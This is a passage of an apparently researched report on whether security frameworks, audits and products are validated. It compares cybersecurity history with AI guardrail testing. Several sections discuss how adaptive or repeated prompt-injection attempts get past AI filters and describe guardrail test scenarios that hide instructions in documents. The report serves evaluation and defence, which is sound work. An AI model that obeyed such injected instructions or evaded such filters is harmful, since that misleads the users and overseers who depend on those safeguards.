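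ISO rules bar certification firms from consulting on the management systems they certify, and since 2025 a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what auditors of AI management systems need to know. These rules make it more likely that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate accurately describes how a company manages AI. But the certificate still isn't evidence that the company's agents resist attack or that the controls on the auditor's list reduce harm.

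### When the audited company pays

A developer could meet all of Desai's conditions and still choose and pay its own auditor. She describes an evaluator who finds a serious vulnerability and a developer who disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. An evaluator with 50 other clients can insist at little risk, but one that gets half its income from the six signatories would be risking a great deal, even if it disclosed that income.

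Financial auditing had this problem long before AI. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the consulting that US auditors may do for the companies they audit, required audit partners to rotate, and created a body to oversee the auditors. Gekker and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI security, along with government spot checks. They also mention the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two of its own inspectors at every operating reactor site and pays their salaries, so they don't depend on the operator for a contract.

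An experiment in pollution control offers evidence that how auditors are paid matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues, describes what happened when a randomly chosen group of factories was instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

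The six AI companies could try something similar by paying into a shared fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because two equally skilled red teams can attack the same model and find different flaws, whereas two inspectors at the same chimney should get roughly the same reading. An auditor who deliberately overlooked a flaw could plausibly blame bad luck.

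Some assessors avoid the conflict by not depending on developers. Someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in a discussion under the blog post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with AI companies would be a pity but would not threaten the organisation's existence. However, a developer can more easily refuse access to an assessor it hasn't hired.

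### Research on whether assessments work

Even honest, well-paid auditors need a method that works. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports the idea that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest, but calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

The research agenda by Gekker and colleagues describes methods for testing compliance with AI security standards as "underdeveloped", even though standards and frameworks have multiplied. The experts they consulted ranked protocols for assessing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among all priorities. Reliable tools don't yet exist for many attacks specific to AI, and some will need technical breakthroughs. The agenda also warns that companies may learn to score well without improving their defences,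 and recommends that auditors test what a company has put in place instead of relying on its documents.

The agenda proposes studies of assessments that would ask questions similar to the three validation questions for frameworks, including whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. It treats all of these studies as work still to be done. Parts of the agenda conflict with the interests of Irregular, which employs some of its writers and sells red-teaming and audits. For example, one passage suggests that government-led red-teaming with access to intelligence can be better than commercial red-teaming.

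Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have built and tried out their own method. An assessor identifies the people in six roles, from the leaders who approved an AI system to the people it affects. The assessor interviews them and collects data, code and documents, then grades each stage of the system's life on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. In one example, a team can earn a high process grade for planning how a system will fit into the organisation's work, but a low outcome grade if the old way of working turns out to be better. One of the four possible overall ratings is that the assessor did not get enough access to judge, an option that auditors under the White House accord could use.

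Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed 11 people across the two organisations, revising their questions and grading scale along the way. They then gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. They report early evidence that the method is sound and usable and can find problems particular to each system.

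Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is modest. The people who designed the method also applied it, and the experts judged it from a description. Neither system was an agent under attack, so a security buyer can learn very little from the pilots. Kim and colleagues also assume, without trying to prove it, that better processes lead to better outcomes. They write that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years, comparing AI systems that go through the process with others that don't. A cheaper first step would be to have two teams grade the same system independently and compare their grades.

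Even so, they have tested more than most. They cite an earlier review that found about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence of being usable or effective. The six companies' auditors will have to choose their methods from a field about this poorly tested, and the first auditors are due to be hired within weeks.

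## How untested advice became mandatory in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is decades older than AI security, so researchers have had time to measure how well some of its advice works, including advice that became mandatory before anyone had tested it. Forced password changes protected accounts much less than people expected, and NIST's guidelines now forbid them. Simulated phishing emails help slightly. "Zero trust", which the White House told federal agencies to plan for in 2021, still seems to lack a comparable test.

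### Zero trust

In older office networks, anyone who got past the firewall could often reach most of the systems inside. Zero trust is a network design that checks who is making each request and what they need, even when the request comes from inside the network. *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), a retrospective by ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, traces the term to a 2010 report by the analyst firm Forrester.

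*No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) introduced zero trust mainly through crime stories. In one, a help-desk worker named Philip Cummings helped a crime ring download credit reports and steal about 30,000 identities. The report also listed 26 insider breaches from the first half of 2010. Forrester said the report drew on its analysts' experience and research, including discussions with users, vendors and regulators. The cases show that insiders can do great harm, but not that zero trust would have stopped them. The downloads continued for two years after Cummings left his job, so cancelling the passwords he knew might have ended the thefts on any kind of network.

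Forrester left testing of its Zero Trust model for later, as Cisco did with its AI framework. Dark Reading's *Forrester Pushes 'Zero Trust' Model For Security* reported that the firm would provide more information so that companies and vendors could "test it out". In November 2010, *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA* (Kindervag, Balaouras and Coit, 2010) set out a network design and cited the same kinds of sources.

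In April 2013, Forrester proposed zero trust to NIST, which was collecting ideas for its first cybersecurity framework. *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013) listed a vice-president of sales as Forrester's contact person. Forrester called its model "proprietary" but vendor-neutral, and "easy to implement". A few pages later, it described the network design as "theoretical" and wrote that some of the technology did not exist yet. It also named five vendors whose products were "poised to function" as the central device. One of them, Palo Alto Networks, hosts copies of both 2010 reports on its website and hired Kindervag in 2017.

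Google provided better evidence that the idea was practical. After hackers broke into its systems in 2009, the company began basing employees' access on who they were and the state of their device, regardless of the network they used. It called the project BeyondCorp and published the first paper about it in 2014. The project showed that a very large company could work this way, but Google had the engineers to build the system itself, and it did not compare its breaches with those of similar companies that kept the older design.

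NIST's Special Publication 800-207, from August 2020, gave agencies a common definition of zero trust and several ways to build it. It also warned that attackers could target the component that decides who gets access. Agencies did not have to follow it until May 2021, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 after Russian hackers had broken into several agencies. The order gave agencies 60 days to plan a move to zero trust, according to GovWin's *OMB Puts Federal Agencies on the Path to Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (2022). In January 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed with memorandum M-22-09, *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), which set goals for the end of September 2024.

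GovWin noted that until the 2024 budget, agencies would have to find the money internally or apply to a modernisation fund. Some of the money may therefore have come from other security work. Vendors responded quickly, and by March 2022 Okta's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) offered agencies help with "the top-priority identity actions".

Since then, people have mostly measured adoption. In September 2024 the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said that the largest agencies had nearly finished the required work. In a Gartner survey published that year, 63% of organisations had at least partly adopted zero trust, and more than half of those said a main reason was its status as an industry best practice. Gartner estimated that a typical zero trust programme reduces an organisation's overall risk by a quarter or less.

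IBM reported in 2022 that breaches cost organisations with zero trust about $1 million less on average. The study covered only breached organisations, and those that can afford zero trust probably have better defences in other areas too. No published study appears to have compared how often similar organisations are breached with and without zero trust.

Some parts of the package have better support. M-22-09 requires agency staff to log in with methods that resist phishing, such as physical security keys. A key will not respond to a fake website, even if the employee is fooled. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. There was no comparison group, but the result fits how the keys work. Google's result is not evidence for dividing up a network or inspecting all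 its traffic, which agencies also had to work on and which can cost far more.

### How analysts shape the markets they describe

Forrester's part in this fits research by Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh, who spent years studying industry analysts, especially Gartner. They argued in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016) and earlier papers that analysts help create the markets they describe. An analyst names a product category and decides which products belong in it. Vendors adjust their products and marketing to be included, and buyers use the category to draw up a shortlist. The resulting sales then make the category look like an accurate description of the market.

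Pollock and Williams do not claim that analysts can create any market they like. Vendors argue with them, some categories never catch on, and analysts learn much of what they know from the buyers who call them for advice. Categories can also be useful, since a hospital choosing between 60 products needs a way to tell which ones do the same job.

In 2013 Forrester conceded that nobody could "simply buy a Zero Trust network". In a later report, which Cisco hosts on its website, Forrester treats the choice of a zero trust platform as vital and tells buyers to reject any vendor whose product cannot connect easily to others. By then there were enough products that Forrester could sell research comparing them.

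An analyst's forecast of what companies will buy can come true partly because the analyst made it. But companies' belief in the forecast doesn't affect whether the products stop attackers. Even if guardian agents sell as well as Gartner predicted, buyers will still need a separate test of whether the products catch misbehaving agents.

### Password rules

The best-known piece of untested security advice, to change passwords regularly, came from governments, which had no product to sell. A 1985 federal standard in NIST's archive gave changing passwords every six months as an example of a rule that a security officer might set. By 1999, the US Department of Energy required its staff to change passwords at least that often (DOE 1999).

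In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote an eight-page appendix on passwords. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) reports that Burr recommended mixing letters, numbers and special characters and changing passwords every 90 days. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr had looked for data to base his advice on but found none, and he was under pressure to finish. His guidance spread to many organisations. STIG Viewer, a website that reproduces US military security rules, lists a control requiring mixed characters and a password change at least every 90 days.

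The reasoning behind forced password changes was sensible, since an attacker who steals a password should lose access when its owner replaces it. But this works only if the attacker cannot guess the new password from the old one. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) reported the first large-scale test of this assumption, after organisations had been forcing changes for over 25 years.

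Researchers obtained scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had made users choose a new password every three months. They unscrambled enough of them to study 7,752 accounts. They then wrote a program that took an old password and tried small edits, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2". They used some of the accounts to find the most common edits and tested the program on the rest. With unlimited guesses, it found a later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. When guessing through a login page, which usually locks after a few mistakes, it succeeded in 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average.

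Zhang and colleagues left out about 2,600 accounts, mostly because they could not unscramble any of the passwords. The owners of those accounts may have chosen better passwords in general, but even if the program had failed on all of them, it would still have succeeded on about 31% of all accounts. Forced changes did some good, since the program failed on most accounts. The researchers could not tell whether frequent changes also led people to choose weaker passwords, because they had no similar data from a system without forced changes.

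The UK government advised against forced password changes in 2015. NIST rewrote its guidance along largely the same lines in June 2017, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London. The new edition said that organisations "should not" require regular changes. That August, Burr told the Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of what he had done. In July 2025, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) strengthened "should not" to "shall not" and banned rules about mixing types of character. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen a password.

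The new rules rely on length instead, requiring at least 15 characters when a password is the only login check. NIST explains that it is hard to estimate how unpredictable a user-chosen password is. It also notes that length and complexity don't help against phishing, because the victim types in the whole password.

NIST took seven years after the study to advise against forced password changes and another eight to ban them, even though it had no sales to protect. By then, other organisations had copied the old advice into their own rules, and some have kept it. The payment card industry's standard still requires a change every 90 days where a password is the only login check, unless the company assesses the risk of each account in real time. It also requires passwords to contain both letters and digits, a rule NIST now forbids.

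### Phishing training

Training against phishing began with academic research. In 2007 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed sending people fake phishing emails and giving a short lesson to anyone who clicked. Early studies of this "embedded training" found that it worked, but most were laboratory experiments with volunteers, who in one study spent 15 minutes on the lesson. Some of the researchers founded a company to sell the training, and the security vendor Proofpoint bought the company in 2018.

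Phishing training then became a routine obligation. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations train staff every year and send them simulated phishing emails every month. Organisations also train staff to satisfy regulations and insurers, according to *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which reports the most detailed trial so far.

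The trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, and covered 19,789 employees over eight monthly campaigns in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked on a fake phishing email saw a training page, which was either general or about that email, and either plain text or interactive. In the fifth group, they saw only an error message. The order of the emails also varied at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the training from that of an especially convincing email.

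On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. In a company of 10,000 where 1,000 people would otherwise click, that difference would still leave about 830 who click, and an attacker may need only one. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

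Ho and colleagues also found out why the training did so little. Only people who clicked saw a lesson, typically about a tenth of the staff in each exercise. Employees spent less than ten seconds on more than half of the lessons and completed only 24% of all lessons. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than people who received one but didn't finish it. This could mean the lessons work, or that careful people are more likely to finish them. The researchers found no link between failing a test and how recently someone had done the hospital's mandatory annual training.

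The trial covered only one organisation, and the control group's error message may have made some people suspicious. The researchers counted clicks, not stolen passwords or infected computers, and did not study whether training makes people report suspicious emails faster. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of another company for 15 months. They found that staff reports were a fast and practical way to detect new attacks, but that the embedded training did not make employees more resistant to phishing and could make them more vulnerable.

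KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital's annual training, rejected the conclusions. Grimes's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, written on the company's behalf, says such studies never run the training as KnowBe4 recommends, with a test at least once a month. The hospital came close, with eight campaigns in ten months. Grimes also cited KnowBe4's own records, in which the share of people who click falls from more than 30% at new customers to under 5%. Security Today's *Report Reveals Security Training Reduces Global Phishing Click Rates by 86%* (2025) reports this result as the 86% reduction in its title.

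KnowBe4's records cover 70,000 customers, many more organisations than any trial, but Grimes mentions no control group. Judging by the San Diego results, a company that sent the vacation email in its first month and the Outlook email a year later could record a 94% fall without training anyone. He also writes that fewer than 3% of KnowBe4's customers have had a breach while they were customers, whereas four in ten companies have one each year. The 3% figure depends on customers telling KnowBe4 about breaches, and companies that pay for training may also spend more on other defences.

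Grimes acknowledged that he has a bias, and *Data Confirms Value of Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing*, which he wrote with Kraemer, includes a section on studies that found no improvement and another on the limits of its own studies. Grimes's best argument is that some phishing emails get past every technical defence, so employees need to know what to do with them. That is a good reason to teach people about phishing, but it doesn't show that a lesson most of them close within ten seconds is worth the cost.

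Later research gives some support to KnowBe4's view that the details matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns at another university. Employees who had clicked on one fake email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of the gap was due to lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that appealed to emotion or encouraged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect.

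Other changes have been less promising. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) found in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* that giving the lesson later, when employees were less busy, worked as well as giving it immediately, and that rewards did not help. Employees who got only a warning about failing future tests did as well as those who got the training, as Ho and colleagues note in their review, and a company could send that warning without buying lessons.

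### Payment card rules

In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which replaced the separate rules that some of them had written. A council founded by the five companies has maintained it since 2006. The card companies' contracts require banks to enforce the standard, and the banks' contracts require shops to follow it, so a shop that doesn't comply may have to pay fines or stop taking cards.

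Some states then wrote the payment card industry's security standard into law, in part or in full. In 2007 Minnesota banned businesses from keeping sensitive card data after a sale. In 2009 Nevada required businesses that accept cards to follow the current version of the whole standard. The private council that writes the standard can therefore change what those businesses must do without a vote in the legislature. In 2010 Washington state protected certified businesses from some of the banks' claims after a breach.

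The card companies knew more than most framework writers because they could see fraud on their own networks. Some of the rules also need little testing, since thieves can't steal card numbers that a shop hasn't kept. But the companies do not appear to have published a comparison of losses between shops that followed the standard and similar shops that didn't.

A Visa executive said in 2009 that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant with the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, at the time of the breach. Heartland Payment Systems had passed its assessment before it discovered one of the largest card thefts in history, and Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies afterwards. Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from its shops.

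Visa's statement may well have been true, but like IBM's figure on access controls, it covers only companies that had suffered a breach. PCI DSS has more than 200 detailed requirements, and investigators who know that a breach happened will nearly always find one that the company had not met. Verizon, which sells assessments against the standard, reported that only 27.9% of the organisations it studied in 2019 had maintained full compliance, so most companies without a breach would probably have failed too. The card companies also had a financial reason to find breached companies non-compliant, because they could then make those companies pay more of the losses.

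### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014 as a certificate for basic security. It covers five controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access, and protection against malicious software. A company can assess itself or pay for the "Plus" version, in which an assessor tests its systems. By October 2014 the government required a certificate from suppliers on some contracts, such as those involving personal data.

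Some testing followed in 2015, when researchers at Lancaster University assessed 200 known vulnerabilities against the networks of small companies. They concluded that the five controls would at least partly mitigate nearly all of the vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the controls block common attacks over the internet when a company applies them properly. It doesn't show how many certified companies do so, or how often attackers use other methods.

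The government now promotes Cyber Essentials by citing insurance data showing that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer claims. Claims are a much more direct measure of harm than the number of certificates, and few other security schemes have a comparable figure. But companies choose whether to get certified, and those that do may already be more careful than others, so some of the difference may be a selection effect.

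Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless ones have a 10% chance, and the certificate makes no difference to either:

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 certified | 900 | 100 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| 1,000 uncertified | 100 | 900 | 1 + 90 = 91 |

The certified companies would make 79% fewer claims, even though the certificate did nothing. The real reduction is larger, and the Lancaster study gives good reason to think some of it comes from the controls. Insurance may also affect the count, because many small British companies get a policy automatically with their certificate and may be less likely to remember to claim on it than companies that chose and paid for one.

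The government could measure the effect by offering free certification to small companies and choosing among the applicants by lottery. The two groups would be equally careful on average, so a difference in their later losses would probably be due to the scheme. The government would have to ask both groups about their losses directly, because the winners would also get the insurance.

### Comparison with AI security

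Some AI security guidance has moved faster than most of these cases. Britain's code of practice for AI became a European Standard in a year, whereas zero trust took more than a decade to go from Forrester's report to a White House order. Cyber Essentials was faster still, but its five controls were already familiar to security staff, while the AI code covers systems that many organisations have only just begun to use.

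AI security has the advantage of quick laboratory tests. Zhang and colleagues needed five years of old passwords, and the San Diego trial needed eight monthly campaigns. Testing a control by attacking an AI agent with and without it would take only weeks, though someone would have to repeat the test for new models and attacks. NIST could run such a test for agent credentials.

| Case | Origin | Speed | Testability | Reversibility |
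|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero trust | An analyst firm, 2010 | Almost 11 years to a federal order | Hard as a whole, easier for parts such as security keys | Low, because agencies have redesigned networks around it |
| Forced password changes | US government, by 1985 | A rule at one department by 1999 | Good, using old password records | NIST advised against them in 2017 and banned them in 2025, but PCI DSS partly keeps them |
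| Phishing training | University research, 2007, then vendors | Official advice in US healthcare by 2023 | Good, because employers can assign staff at random | Easy to stop, but regulators and insurers expect it |
| PCI DSS | Card companies, 2004 | Binding through contracts from the start, and law in Nevada within five years | Possible, but card companies hold much of the fraud data | The council can revise it, and Nevada's law follows |
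| Cyber Essentials | UK government, 2014 | Four months to a contract requirement | Good, if the government offers certificates by lottery | The government can change the five controls |
| AI security guidance | Vendors, OWASP, NIST and other public bodies, mostly since 2023 | One year from British code to European Standard, though most guidance is still voluntary | Good in the laboratory, poor for real incidents | Fairly high now, but lower once contracts and audits depend on it |

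## What independent testing of security products has shown

Laboratories have tested antivirus software, firewalls and other security products for decades, and vendors have argued with them for much of that time. In 2026 the testing firms NSS Labs and SecureIQLab published methods for testing products that filter the inputs and outputs of AI models. Unlike most certification audits, these tests involve attacking the product.

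### What makes a test informative

If a vendor advertises that its filter blocked 98% of prompt injections in a test, it may have chosen attacks the filter already recognised. A vendor can also tune its product to a lab's attacks after seeing them once. To prevent this, NSS Labs (2009) used different versions of its attacks in its public tests than in the private tests it ran for vendors. A product's score would drop in the public test if it recognised only the attacks from the private one, but would stay about the same if it could recognise any attack on a particular flaw.

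Real attackers also change their methods when something fails. Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes a test of the company's own website firewall, in which the tester adapted each request to what the firewall had just blocked or let through. The test found gaps that a fixed list of attacks might have missed. In AI security, too, published defences that did well on fixed tests have done badly against attackers who adapt.

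Even an attacker who doesn't adapt can succeed by trying repeatedly. If a filter stops 95% of attempts, and each attempt has the same separate chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times will probably get through at least once:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A vendor that can decide whether to publish after seeing the result can make an average product look good. Suppose a filter really stops 80% of attacks, and its vendor commissions five tests of 50 randomly chosen attacks each. The results will vary by chance, and the best of the five will average about 86%. If the vendor publishes only that result, the figure will be too high even if all five tests were honest.

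Testing labs have different rules for publishing results. SE Labs' *Public and private testing* says that vendors in its comparative tests must commit to publication before the test starts, but a vendor that takes a test alone can decide afterwards whether to publish. AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026) names only the products that passed, which it calls "a very limited number". Customers whose product isn't listed can't tell whether it failed or wasn't tested.

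Fees from vendors can influence a lab even if no vendor interferes with a test. AV-Comparatives lets vendors enter its public tests for free but may charge them for feedback and for the right to use its logos. A vendor with a bad result has little reason to pay for a logo, so a lab that charges for logos earns more when more products do well. AV-Comparatives also gets public money, including from the European Union, which makes it less dependent on vendors' fees.

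### False alarms and base rates

A test must also include harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack. False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests, and one request in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million requests, 100 are attacks:

Attacks caught: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Normal requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

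False alarms for each attack caught: 9,999 ÷ 95 ≈ 105

If employees spent two minutes on each alert, they would need about 336 hours to find the 95 attacks, and the filter would still have missed five. If the filter blocked requests automatically, it would reject almost 10,000 legitimate ones. The company would probably make the filter less sensitive, so it would catch fewer attacks than in the test.

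A lab can easily miss this problem because attacks usually make up a much larger share of its samples. With 1,000 attacks and 1,000 normal requests, the same filter would catch 950 attacks and raise only ten false alarms.

CLS Security Labs' *NIST AI RMF Use Case Profile* (2026) reports that the lab's own filter blocked 99.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless requests. The table compares that filter with three hypothetical ones, again assuming one attack per 10,000 requests.

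| Filter | Attacks caught | Normal requests flagged | False alarms for each attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter above | 95% | 1% | 105 |
| One that catches more attacks | 99% | 1% | 101 |
| One that raises fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.1% | 11 |
| CLS Security Labs' filter | 99.9% | 4.8% | 480 |

The last row may be unfair to CLS if it shows false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks, which testers often choose on purpose. For example, Amazon's cloud business built a benchmark to check whether AI models can tell real vulnerabilities from safe code that looks risky, and *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports many false positives. Difficult samples are useful for comparing products, but they overstate how often a product will raise false alarms in ordinary use. A company can measure its own rate by running a filter for a week without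 letting it block anything, then checking what it flagged.

### The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization

In February 2008, more than 40 security technologists and testers met in Bilbao to set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). AMTSO's *Security Software Industry Takes First Steps Towards Forming Anti-malware Testing Standards Organization* (2008) explains that products had become more complex and many existing tests could no longer evaluate them properly. In BetaNews' *Security companies forge an anti-malware standards organization* (2008), Righard Zwienenberg of the vendor Norman complained that most tests had a different winner and that testers usually did not describe their methods.

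AMTSO's first principles required testers to be open about their methods and to check that their malicious samples really were malicious, as eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step* reported. Mislabeled samples can reverse a ranking. If 50 of a lab's 1,000 "malicious" files are harmless, a perfect product will score 95%, while a product that blocks every file will score 100%.

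AMTSO is a non-profit whose stated purpose includes improving business conditions for the development and testing of anti-malware products. Vendors belong to it, so they help write the rules for testing their own products. But during a dispute in 2017, AMTSO supported testers' right to check vendors' "bold claims". Sophos endorsed this position in *Independent testing isn't perfect but it still helps make security products better* (2017).

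### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

In 2016 the security vendor CrowdStrike hired the testing firm NSS Labs to run private tests of Falcon, its product for detecting attacks on computers. CrowdStrike ended the arrangement over the quality of the tests, in which the detections included legitimate programs such as Skype. NSS Labs then got Falcon through a reseller and included it in a public comparison.

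CrowdStrike sued in February 2017 to stop NSS Labs from publishing test results for its Falcon product. A federal court in Delaware refused to block the release because the company had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs from Publishing Test Results*. That reason was unrelated to the test's accuracy. NSS Labs then released the report, in which Falcon was one of two products rated "Caution".

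In May 2019 NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled, and NSS Labs retracted its test result. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that NSS Labs admitted it had not completed the test or properly enabled Falcon's prevention features. The settlement is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the admission came from re-examining the test and how far from the cost of continuing the legal dispute. Still, a product will do badly in a test if its protection is switched off. A lab can avoid this mistake by letting vendors check the settings before testing begins.

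In September 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, accusing them of conspiring to boycott it. It also complained that vendors' licences restricted comparative testing, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike responds to NSS Labs lawsuit over product testing*. CrowdStrike replied that NSS Labs was a "pay-to-play" business that obtained products by fraud. In August 2019 a judge dismissed the antitrust claims, partly because NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. The judge let NSS Labs amend its complaint, as TechTarget reported, but it dropped the case that December. The complaint about licences deserves attention whether or not there was a conspiracy, because a vendor that can forbid comparative tests can prevent bad results from being produced at all.

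NSS Labs closed on 15 October 2020, blaming the pandemic. Former employees told TechTarget's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020) that its money problems had started well before then, and some thought the antitrust suit had been expensive and unwinnable. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs' Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020) quotes one former employee as saying that most of its income came from vendors, some of whom had come to see its tests as unreliable. Its founder, Bob Walder, said the firm had paid for its comparative tests itself. These accounts of its funding could both be true, since NSS Labs recovered the cost of those tests partly by selling marketing rights after publication and also sold private tests to vendors.

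Vikram Phatak, a former chief executive of NSS Labs, bought some of the firm's assets and relaunched it in July 2025. NSS Labs (2025) announced that it would sell confidential tests to vendors, buyers and service providers. It also works on public tests for CyberRatings.org, a non-profit that Phatak founded after the original firm closed. In *Testing for Security Vendors*, NSS Labs promises vendors that its results will help them "support marketing claims with credible data".

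The original NSS Labs advised buyers in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* to "follow the money" and to assume that a vendor had paid for any test that no product failed. The relaunched firm's *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) covers one product, which scored 98.85%. The original firm's rule is too crude to establish who paid for this test. The report usefully includes false alarms, showing that the product wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 harmless samples. But buyers can't tell whether 98.85% is a good score until NSS Labs publishes results for competing products, as it says it will.

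Public tests can also get products fixed, which benefits even customers who never read the results. A 2025 comparison of enterprise firewalls revealed ways for attackers to get past several of them. Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet confirmed patches within days of publication, according to NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*.

### The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations

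MITRE, which also maintains ATLAS, tests security products without declaring a winner. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2019, testers imitate the documented methods of a particular hacking group, and MITRE publishes what each product detected. Vendors take part voluntarily, and anyone can read the results for free. In 2020 the programme's director, Frank Duff, told Dark Reading that he did not consider it a "one-stop shop", since MITRE did not measure things like how much a product slowed down a computer.

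Vendors declared themselves the winners of MITRE's evaluations. In *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Viscusi writes that SentinelOne "demonstrated its dominance" by detecting all 80 simulated attacks. Palo Alto Networks advertises 100% detection of attackers' techniques in two consecutive evaluations, including the 2024 one.

A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming a 100% score has probably shown only the results that suit it, used unrealistic settings or treated the exercise as a competition. The settings are especially important because a vendor can make its product sensitive enough to catch everything in a test, but a customer using the same settings might get hundreds of false alarms for each real attack.

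The number of participants in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 in 2022 to 29, then 19, then 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) described Microsoft's decision as particularly surprising because the company had used its ranking in its marketing.

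All three said the evaluation took resources they wanted to use elsewhere. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritise its product and engineering work, and Palo Alto Networks said it wanted to change the focus of its engineering and testing. This is plausible, since preparing for a test takes engineers' time. A vendor already advertising a 100% score also can't improve it and might lose it, though none of the three gave this as a reason. Because Microsoft withdrew and CrowdStrike stayed in, a company choosing between them could no longer compare them in the latest results.

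### Two methods for testing AI filters

NSS Labs (2026) said in March that nobody had yet independently validated AI guardrails through standardised testing. On 28 April it released its own test method, which covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft, agents' use of tools and the guardrail's effect on speed (NSS Labs, 2026). The testers run hundreds of thousands of attack variations, and vendors do not see all the test cases in advance.

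The firm tests each product only on the features its vendor has publicly documented and does not plan to name a single winner. This is fair to a small company that sells one good filter, but it also lets a vendor avoid a bad score by not advertising a weak feature. Buyers should therefore check which areas have no score before comparing scores.

NSS Labs (2026) says it developed the method with "the major players" in the market and wrote two earlier papers on AI security with Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and F5. F5 sells the kind of AI security software that NSS Labs plans to test, so it has little reason to suggest testing the attacks its own product handles worst.

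SecureIQLab gives more detail about its test in *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), which lists 18 products the company considered, from vendors such as Google, Cloudflare and HiddenLayer. The test has 32 scenarios. In 24 of them, testers check whether the product catches attacks and other harmful content, such as instructions hidden in a document. The other eight use harmless requests that a filter might mistake for attacks, such as training material about prompt injection. Each product runs on its default settings, and the schedule includes time to confirm the configuration with vendors, a step that might have prevented the dispute over Falcon.

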